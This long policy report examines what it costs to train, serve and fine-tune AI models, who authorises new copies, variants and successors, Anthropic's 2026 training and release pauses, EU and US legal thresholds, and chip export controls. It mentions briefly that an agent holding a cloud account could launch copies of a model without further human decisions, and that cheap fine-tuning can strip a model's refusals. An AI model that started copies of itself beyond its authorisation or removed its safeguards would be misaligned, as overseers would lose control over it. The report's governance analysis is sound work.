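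If the example model had the same ratios, its $5.9 million final run would be part of a research programme that spent between $26 million and $62 million on compute. This range is very uncertain, partly because a single video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of the estimate for MiniMax's final runs. The ratios also measure spending rather than FLOP, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does.

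Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because a company that already knows what works can skip some of the experiments. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Staff cost less than compute, at least at the Chinese companies. In Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on research compute in the first half of the year. The staff figures include employees who don't train models.

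Frontier runs are far larger than the example. The largest that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 185 times as much. At the same price and utilisation, it would cost $1.1 billion, and xAI would also have had to pay for experiments.

### Serving millions of users

A popular model can use more compute answering requests than it used in training. Suppose 100 million people use the example model, and each sends and receives a total of 5,000 tokens a day. Processing a prompt token takes the same 2N as generating one, so all 500 billion daily tokens count. After 90 days, the service has processed 45 trillion tokens, which takes as much compute as the training run.

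Agents can generate the same load with far fewer users. Quartz (2026) reports that Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found agentic coding tasks consume 1,000 times more tokens than chat and ordinary code reasoning. If 100,000 programmers each used 1,000 times as many tokens as the people in the example, they would generate the same load as all 100 million.

OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens in their work on the Navier–Stokes problem. If OpenAI trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, generating the 130 billion would have taken about 0.3% of the arithmetic used in training, whatever the model's size. This estimate excludes the text the agents read, which may have been much longer.

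The evidence from company accounts is mixed. The table estimates spending on final runs by applying Denain and Wu's shares for those runs to Epoch AI's spending figures. The Anthropic row uses OpenAI's 2024 share, which may not be accurate for Anthropic.

| Company and period | Research compute | Of which final runs (rough) | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $390 million | $2.7 billion |
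| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $32 million | $38 million |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $23 million | $9 million |

On these figures, Anthropic spent about seven times as much on serving its models as on the final training runs that produced them, but less than it spent on research as a whole. MiniMax spent about the same on serving as on final runs, and Z.ai, which had few paying users, spent less on serving than on final runs. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative. It based them on press reports and calculated the serving figure from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion.

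Spending has risen steeply since then. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of revenue, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). That would pay for more than 1,600 training runs like the one in the example. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The quarterly figure covers research as well as serving, and Sacra, which analyses private companies, warns against reading it as the cost of answering customers' requests.

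When training ends, the developer also has enough chips to run many copies of the model. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on how many human-level AI systems the world could run, quotes an estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it in parallel, each producing ten words a second. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expects the resources used to train a future model to be enough to run millions of "instances" of it.

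In the example, a thousand chips that finish the training run in 90 days could then serve about 115,000 sessions at 50 tokens a second each, at the same utilisation. At 5% utilisation they could serve about 16,000. In either case, at most 1,000 copies would be running, because an 80 GB chip has room for only one set of 60 GB weights. The "copies" and "instances" in such estimates are mostly sessions.

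### How falling costs affect each form

Developers need less compute each year to train an equally capable model, because designs, data and training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a successor as capable as the example model would take 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train after one year and 7.5 × 10²² after two. At a constant price per GPU-hour, the cost of the final training run would fall from $5.9 million to $990,000 and then to $165,000.

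Other estimates differ widely. An earlier study of models from 2012 to 2023 found gains of about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, by drawing a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. At MIRI's rates, the $5.9 million run would cost between $100,000 and $370,000 a year later.

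The higher figures may overstate the gain in efficiency, because a model that was cheap to train may have learned from an expensive one. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. The student's compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher, so some of the apparent gain may be ability that another company paid to develop.

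Matching an old model takes less compute over time, but leading developers use the efficiency gains to build better models. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If both trends continued for two years, matching today's best model would take a thirty-sixth of the compute originally used to train it, while training the new best model would take 25 times the original amount.

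The effect on variants and running copies depends on where the efficiency comes from. Suppose a sixfold gain lets a developer reach the same ability with 30 billion weights and 2.5 trillion training tokens. Fine-tuning and running the new model would take the same compute as before. If the developer instead needed 12 billion weights and 6 trillion tokens, both would take about 40% as much. A better fine-tuning method that needs fewer examples can also reduce the compute needed to make a variant.

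None of this makes an existing model smaller. A running copy of the original 30 billion weights still takes 2N operations per token, though newer chips, better serving software and rounded weights can make it cheaper to run. Epoch AI reports that the price of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Much of that fall can come from switching to a smaller or more efficient model, so any given old model hasn't necessarily become that much cheaper to run.

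The rent for the same chip can rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts for an H100 went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so the same job cost 38% more at the new rate.

Total spending on serving has grown even though tokens have become cheaper. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which a technology becomes more efficient and people use so much more of it that total consumption rises. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* estimated that the number of tokens the world could serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold.

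## Who authorizes each form today?

Launching a copy of Kimi K3 took about $16 of chip time, while the final training run for a frontier model can cost a billion dollars. People seldom decide whether to launch a particular copy. They set limits in advance, and software starts and stops copies within them. A large training run needs a decision from the company's leaders.

| Form | Who has a say | What they decide | Case by case? |
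|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a closed model | Capacity planners | How many chips the model gets | No, they set a total |
| | Autoscaling software | When to start or stop a copy | Yes, within limits that people set |
| | Customers and their agents | How many requests to send | Yes, but they don't choose the number of copies |
| Copy of an open-weight model | Anyone with the weights and hardware | Whether to run it | Yes |
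| | Cloud provider | How many chips an account can rent | Usually not |
| Variant of a closed model | The developer's researchers | Which training runs to launch | Yes, within a compute budget |
| | Customers of a fine-tuning service | What to train the variant on | Yes, within the provider's terms |
| Variant of an open-weight model | The original developer | The terms of the licence | Usually not |
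| | Anyone with the weights | Whether and how to alter them | Yes |
| Large successor | Executives | Whether and when to train it | Yes |
| | Boards and investors | How much the company can spend | Mostly overall budgets |
| | Chip and power suppliers | How much capacity to sell | By contract, not by model |

### Running copies

At a company that serves its own closed model, capacity planners forecast demand, divide the chips between research and customers, and reserve more from cloud providers. They might give one model 10,000 chips in one region. Software then sets how many copies run on those chips at any given time.

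Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing software across many machines, can answer it with a simple rule:

copies wanted = copies running × current load ÷ target load, rounded up

Suppose 20 copies are running at 90% of their capacity and the target is 60%. The rule gives 20 × 90 ÷ 60 = 30, so Kubernetes starts ten more. If the load on those 30 copies falls to 20% overnight, the rule gives 10, and Kubernetes stops twenty. An engineer chose the target and the minimum and maximum number of copies, perhaps months earlier. With a maximum of 25, Kubernetes would have started only five more copies, and each copy would have run at 72% of its capacity, above the 60% target.

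Customers of a closed model can't normally start a copy themselves. They send requests, up to a limit the provider sets for each account, and the software adds copies in response to the combined load. Agents' requests add to that load too. If Kimi K2.6 starts 300 sub-agents while every existing copy is full, and each new copy can handle 49 requests at a time, serving them all at once takes seven more copies. The user requests a task, the agent divides it up, and the autoscaling software launches the copies. People set the limits on the agent's spending and the software's scaling beforehand, without knowing about the task.

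Anyone who has an open-weight model's file can start a copy. Someone who runs Gemma 4 on a graphics card at home doesn't need anyone's approval, and Google can't withdraw a copy it doesn't host. Someone who rents the hardware also needs a cloud account. The cloud provider typically takes payment details and sets a quota on the number of chips the account can use at once. An employee may review a request for a larger quota, but they approve an amount of hardware and may never learn which model will run on it.

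An agent with access to a cloud account could take the same steps. The last human decision would then be to give it the account and a spending limit.

### Variants

Researchers at an AI company make variants all the time, because every fine-tuning experiment produces one. A manager typically grants a team some compute, and the team decides what to run. Most variants never leave the company. A variant meant for customers needs separate approval, usually after safety tests.

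Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the provider's software screens them, trains the variant and stores it on the provider's machines. The customer decides to make each variant, while the provider sets usage terms in advance and can later shut a variant down. Since the customer never receives the weights, the provider also controls who runs them.

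The terms of closed models often forbid customers from using the outputs to train a competing model. This is hard to enforce because the developer has to recognise distillation among ordinary requests.

For open-weight models, the licence replaces individual approval. Common licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone alter a model and share the result without asking. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 also lets most people do this, under its terms, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must request permission, which Meta can refuse.

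The developer of a merged model may have to comply with the licences of several parent models. Sakana AI released its merged Japanese maths model under Microsoft's research licence because that licence covered WizardMath, one of the parents.

Licences restrain people who want to stay within the law, though not always. Many of the licence changes that Laufer and colleagues found on Hugging Face may have broken the parent model's terms. Hugging Face can remove a model from its site, but it can't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

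### Successors

Executives decide whether to train a large successor, how big to make it and when to start. They need money and hardware, so other people also have influence, but rarely over a particular model. Investors fund the company. The board approves large commitments, such as a contract for a new data centre. Chip makers and power companies agree to deliver capacity, often years before anyone has designed the model that will use it. Any of them could prevent a training run by refusing, and governments can also intervene through export controls.

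Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent trust meant to keep the company to its public mission. The trust can request an outside review of the company's regular risk reports. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, says the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report and recommends that it do so next time.

Small successors don't need this chain of approval. Training a model with 100 million weights on two billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about one hour on a single H100, which a student can rent for about $3. The chain exists because large models are expensive, and it would presumably get shorter if they became cheap.

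Moonshot AI has published Kimi K3's weights but still decides whether to train its next model. It has no control over whether a rival trains a successor on Kimi K3's outputs, beyond any restrictions in the licence.

### Anthropic's decisions of November 2026

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposed new laws for frontier AI and described several decisions Anthropic had already made. Those decisions affect different forms of reproduction.

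The first concerns a successor. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory in January. Amodei wrote that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety and security work. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it has also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal.

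Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models after finding that its misuse classifiers, which screen for dangerous uses, were not good enough for more capable models. Separately, it delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Both decisions concern running copies, since they determine who can use weights that already exist.

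Some news reports confused the pause on release with the pause on pretraining. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to the latest model's public release. But the passages it quotes from Amodei's essay give no length for the release pause, which lasts until the classifiers improve. The six weeks apply to pretraining, and a model that hasn't been trained yet would be many months from release anyway.

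Neither the delay nor the release pause reduces the number of copies already running. Rojas notes that customers can still use Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic can start more copies of each whenever demand rises.

Permissions to train a model, use it internally and sell it are separate, and a model can get one without getting the next. thezvi describes an example from Anthropic's August report. The company had a model, called only "Model 2", that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and it planned to run copies only internally, for its own staff.

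Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on the capabilities of future models, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company calls this an experiment. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. It doesn't limit the number of copies, and Anthropic can still use older models for the same research.

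None of these decisions stops Anthropic from making variants. Rojas cites a footnote in which Amodei says smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the delay, but far from all of it.

### How much difference do the delays make?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how the 42-day pretraining delay would affect the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that it pushes their arrival back by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates it.

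This doesn't quite contradict Amodei's footnote, which was about the delay to one company's next model. The forecast is about dangerous capabilities, which might also come from better variants of existing models. Amodei also argued that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That could be true of Anthropic's competitive position even if the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

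The forecasters expect more from the waiting period:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout rapid AI progress | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

These are medians of wide distributions, from a model of events that nobody has seen yet. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. But Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier, and the wait that Amodei proposes writing into law covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities".

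Suppose a company fine-tunes its best model once a month and each variant is 3% better at research than the last. If every variant has to wait, the company is always working with a model that is at least two weeks old. If only large advances have to wait, it can use each variant immediately, and after a year its research model will be about 43% better. OpenAI's agents switched to a further trained version of their model in the middle of the Navier–Stokes work. Whether such a switch would restart the waiting period depends on whether the rule covers every variant or only large advances.

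Outsiders also have trouble checking a promise of this kind. Commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a sham pause. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture might be able to tell whether a pause is real, since Anthropic has given them what it calls employee-like access, but this depends on what they can see and publish.

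### Who can make a company wait?

Anthropic decided all this itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) contrasts the 14 days with the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends, and attributes the gap to competition and pressure from investors. But Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

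OpenAI's pause in July was less voluntary. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In both cases, the company that wanted the new model also decided when it was safe to continue.

Many people inside these companies think this arrangement is inadequate. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to control the pace of development across the whole frontier don't exist yet. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September 2026 that earlier slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing".

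Amodei wants the government to be able to block both commercial releases and internal training or deployment if they pose an unacceptable risk. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested new legislation could empower a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to decide when a pause is warranted. That would give someone outside the company a role in approving a successor.

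The voluntary arrangement now in place is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms more bluntly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." After the signing, the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

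Internal controls and audits could make a company's approvals more careful, but the company would still be the one giving them. A company that ignores a voluntary commitment is more likely to face embarrassment than punishment.

### When does the law treat a changed model as a new one?

Laws on frontier AI mostly place duties on a model's developer, so they have to specify when someone who alters a model counts as the developer of a new one.

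The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, including documentation and a copyright policy. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model is general-purpose, as a rough guide, if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

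Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider under the guidelines if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The example model with 30 billion weights took 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the threshold is 9 × 10²³ FLOP, equivalent to training all its weights on another five trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would use 1/50,000 of that compute.

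Developers of closed models, and some developers of open ones, don't publish their training compute. If the modifier can't find or estimate this figure, the guidelines substitute a third of the general threshold: 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Modifying it with a third of that compute would cost about $370 million at the prices used above, while reaching the substitute threshold would cost about $7 million.

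Under the guidelines, a model begins with its large pretraining run, and the original developer's later work on it counts as part of the same model. OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini would therefore presumably be the same model as GPT-4o, since they build on it. For a single developer, then, the EU's line between models is close to the line between variants and successors. But an outsider's variant can count as a new model if the outsider trains it for long enough.

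California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. A company qualifies as a frontier developer only if it has used that much compute itself or intends to.

Suppose company A trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The results then depend on who continues the work:

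| What happens next | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A adds 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning | Still the same model from the same provider | The total is now 1.1 × 10²⁶, so it becomes a frontier model |
| B adds the same amount to A's published weights | B becomes a provider, since it used 37.5% of the original compute | B used too little compute itself to be a frontier developer |
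| B fine-tunes A's weights with 10²⁰ FLOP | B does not become a provider | B is not a frontier developer |
| B trains a new model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | B is the provider of a new model | B is a frontier developer |

These are plain readings of the rules and have no legal force, and the Commission's guidelines don't bind courts either. The Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models only from August 2026, so disputes have had little time to clarify the details.

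SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't set a numerical threshold for "substantially", so developers decide which modifications qualify. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have to explain in their published safety framework how they decide.

"Deploy" here means making the model available to someone outside the company. A model used only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2, wouldn't require a transparency report, however many copies the company ran. Large developers must still send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

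New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments replaced much of the bill's original language with California's definitions, and the act now has the same threshold as California's law, 10²⁶ operations, with later fine-tuning included in the total. The version that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. That test would have covered some successors that were cheap to train because they were distilled from an expensive model.

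Federal law could still override the states. Lotz reports that debate over this continues in Washington, and that Amodei wants any federal bill mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed.

All of these thresholds measure how much compute a modification uses, which is a poor guide to its effects. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals with a small fraction of the compute used to train it. Merging is an even clearer case, since averaging two models takes far less than a third of the original training compute. Compute is still useful to lawmakers because a company can calculate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree on how dangerous the result is.

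### When do companies repeat their safety tests?

Testing every variant thoroughly would be impractical, so companies set thresholds for retesting. In its first safety framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute counts efficiency gains as if they were extra hardware. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

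If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a developer using the same amount of hardware would reach Anthropic's fourfold mark in about nine months, so the six-month rule would usually have applied first. That rule also prevented a company from avoiding new tests by making many small changes, each too minor to require them on its own.

Anthropic has since moved to periodic risk reports that each cover several models. thezvi points out that the August report covers only the period up to 15 July, which is a long gap at the current pace. The company has also made some of its risk thresholds more specific. thezvi expects frontier companies to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but also to take precautions with a model that is plainly dangerous even if it is technically below the threshold. If so, companies use the written thresholds as guidance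 but still make the final decision themselves.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies more on judgement. It covers new frontier models the company plans to release, as well as incremental updates and distilled models that are unexpectedly capable. A change in how people can use an existing model may also require new assessments, even if its weights stay the same. The framework's examples include letting customers fine-tune the model and publishing its weights.

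The last provision is unusual because it reflects how a decision about access can matter as much as a change to the model. A closed model that passes its tests may have safeguards in the surrounding software, but once the weights are public, anyone can run a copy without those safeguards.

### Does any rule limit the number of running copies?

None of the thresholds in these laws is based on the number of running copies. If nothing else changes, a company that has met its duties for a model can run ten copies or ten million without crossing another threshold.

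Some rules depend on how widely people use a model. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took less than 10²⁵ FLOP. One of the criteria is the model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the European market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Because this threshold counts customers, a million copies working inside their developer's own laboratory would add nothing to the total. Passing the threshold can bring new duties, but it doesn't require the provider to switch anything off. Meta's 700-million-user clause has a similar limitation, since it counts people who use a company's products, whether or not those products run Llama.

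Companies limit how many copies of a model can run at once through autoscaling maximums, cloud quotas and caps on customers' requests. Engineers and managers set these limits to control costs and share out scarce chips, and they can raise them without asking a regulator. Anthropic's restriction on one model's internal deployment is closer to a safety limit on running copies, but it covers only that model and the company can lift it whenever it wants.

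A proposed cap on the compute that companies use for AI research would come closer, because it would indirectly limit the number of copies. Each copy needs memory and arithmetic, so a research department with a fixed allowance could run only so many. Lifland prefers the cap. According to Johnson, Amodei has said he is open to it but is more enthusiastic about blocking the training and deployment of models that lack adequate safeguards, because that approach rewards companies for making their models safer.

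## Can control of compute stop a successor from being trained?

A government could try to prevent a training run by keeping the developer from getting enough chips. In practice this can't stop every successor, since a student can train a tiny one for about $3 and a thousand H100s can train the example model with 30 billion weights in 90 days. Stopping a successor at the frontier is more plausible, and delaying one is easier still.

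### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for governing AI through control of compute. Anyone can copy algorithms and data at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects that regulators can count, suppliers can refuse to sell, and inspectors can find when many are kept together. The supply chain is also unusually narrow. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designs most of those.

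At 35% utilisation, a frontier training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 80 million H100-hours, or 37,000 H100 chips running for 90 days, at a rental cost of about $220 million. If each chip used 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site would need 56 megawatts. A run the size of Grok 4's would need five times as many chips and five times as much power. Few companies own that many chips. The chips normally have to be close together, because they exchange corrections after every training step, and a building that uses that much electricity is hard to hide.

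In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for an inspector to check what chips were doing. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the training. The inspector could then repeat part of the run and see whether it produced the same snapshot.

Sastry and colleagues did not think control of compute was enough by itself. They warned that better algorithms and hardware could weaken it, and that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

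### What the law controls now

| Lever | What it could catch | What it would miss | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Large purchases by companies in restricted countries | Smuggled chips, chips made in China, and runs in the US | In force |
| Limits on remote rental | Large clusters that Chinese companies rent abroad | Small rentals, and rentals in the US | In force since 19 November |
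| Customer checks by cloud providers | Restricted customers using a front company | Developers with their own chips | A condition of some exports |
| Reporting of large runs | Runs that developers disclose | Secret runs | In force in the EU; no federal requirement in the US |
| Licensing of large runs | Any run above a threshold | Runs that nobody detects | Only proposed in the US and the EU |
| Location checks on chips | Chips that have left their approved site | What a chip is computing, and for whom | In a bill before Congress |

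The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but it has not tightened the restrictions every year. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's export office, BIS (2026), moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory. *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* summarises the several conditions sellers have to meet, which include checking customers' identities and giving BIS a list of any remote users in China and several other countries.

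Until November, a Chinese company could avoid the controls by renting chips in a third country. BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop this. The licence requirement applies to the hardware, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres that already do this have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face export restrictions.

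"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 35% utilisation, 760 H100s would take four months to train the example model, 12 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and 60 years to complete one the size of Grok 4's. A site below the threshold could therefore train a small successor, but a customer would have to combine several sites to train a frontier one.

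The November rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many US-owned buyers. It formally repeals most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

Rules about training runs are weaker. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers report runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Biden administration also proposed that all US cloud providers verify their foreign customers, but left office without finishing the rule. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission when a model reaches the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, but doesn't need permission to train the model.

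### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to show whether they have been diverted. One option is for a trusted server to send the chip a message and measure how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If a chip meant for Singapore were in Beijing, it couldn't reply that quickly to a server in Singapore.

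The Semiconductor Industry Association called the chip-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could track chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays this from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's questions.

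The bill may not lead to pings at all. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose inspections instead. These need only be "periodic", so a smuggler who knew the date could move chips back in time. The department would also have up to a year to impose the first requirements. Rehman has no legal training, but these points come directly from the bill's text. In November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in its annual defence legislation.

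### How well do the export controls work?

Chip smuggling appears to be common. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that since 2024 the US has also been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips.

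The total could be far larger. *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. At 1.5 kilowatts each, that is about a million chips, or 27 times the number needed for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Much of the evidence for this figure is private, but some comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping there. That gap doesn't prove smuggling, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them, and ordinary servers are legal. Prices are stronger evidence, since servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for an ordinary server. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 per server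 and eight chips in each, that would be 220,000 chips. Some may have been legal, since exporters could apply for H200 licences from January.

These chips probably have many owners, and a thousand companies with 200 chips each can't easily train a frontier model together. But a single well-funded developer would need only a fraction of them. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 almost four years after the controls began, so the controls haven't stopped Chinese companies from training very large successors, though they may have delayed those models or made them smaller.

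The November rule has already affected the market for rented chips. Customers or suppliers have since delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion in AI cloud business, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported by AIAIAI.FYI. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese companies may respond by training at home and serving their models from abroad. They would then depend more on smuggled, licensed and Chinese-made chips for training. Another gap is that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the US and use them from China, as Nanos and colleagues note.

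### Do better algorithms make the controls useless?

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. These models therefore fell below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that some of them set new performance records, and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

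backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so there is no large hidden stage to add. One proposed agreement, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to use them dangerously. If dangerous models need less compute than the planners assumed, a secret project could succeed sooner.

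But 10²⁶ FLOP is still 37,000 H100s running for three months. Kaplan also wrote only "most", so the strongest and most dangerous models may have used more. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov suggests that Claude Fable 5.0 may have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, though his numbers are guesses.

Finding better algorithms also takes compute. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute for research and serving in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, at $220 million, would cost about 2% of that. A developer with only enough chips for the final run could not have done the experiments that made that run so cheap.

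Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt to estimate how much the experiments matter:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

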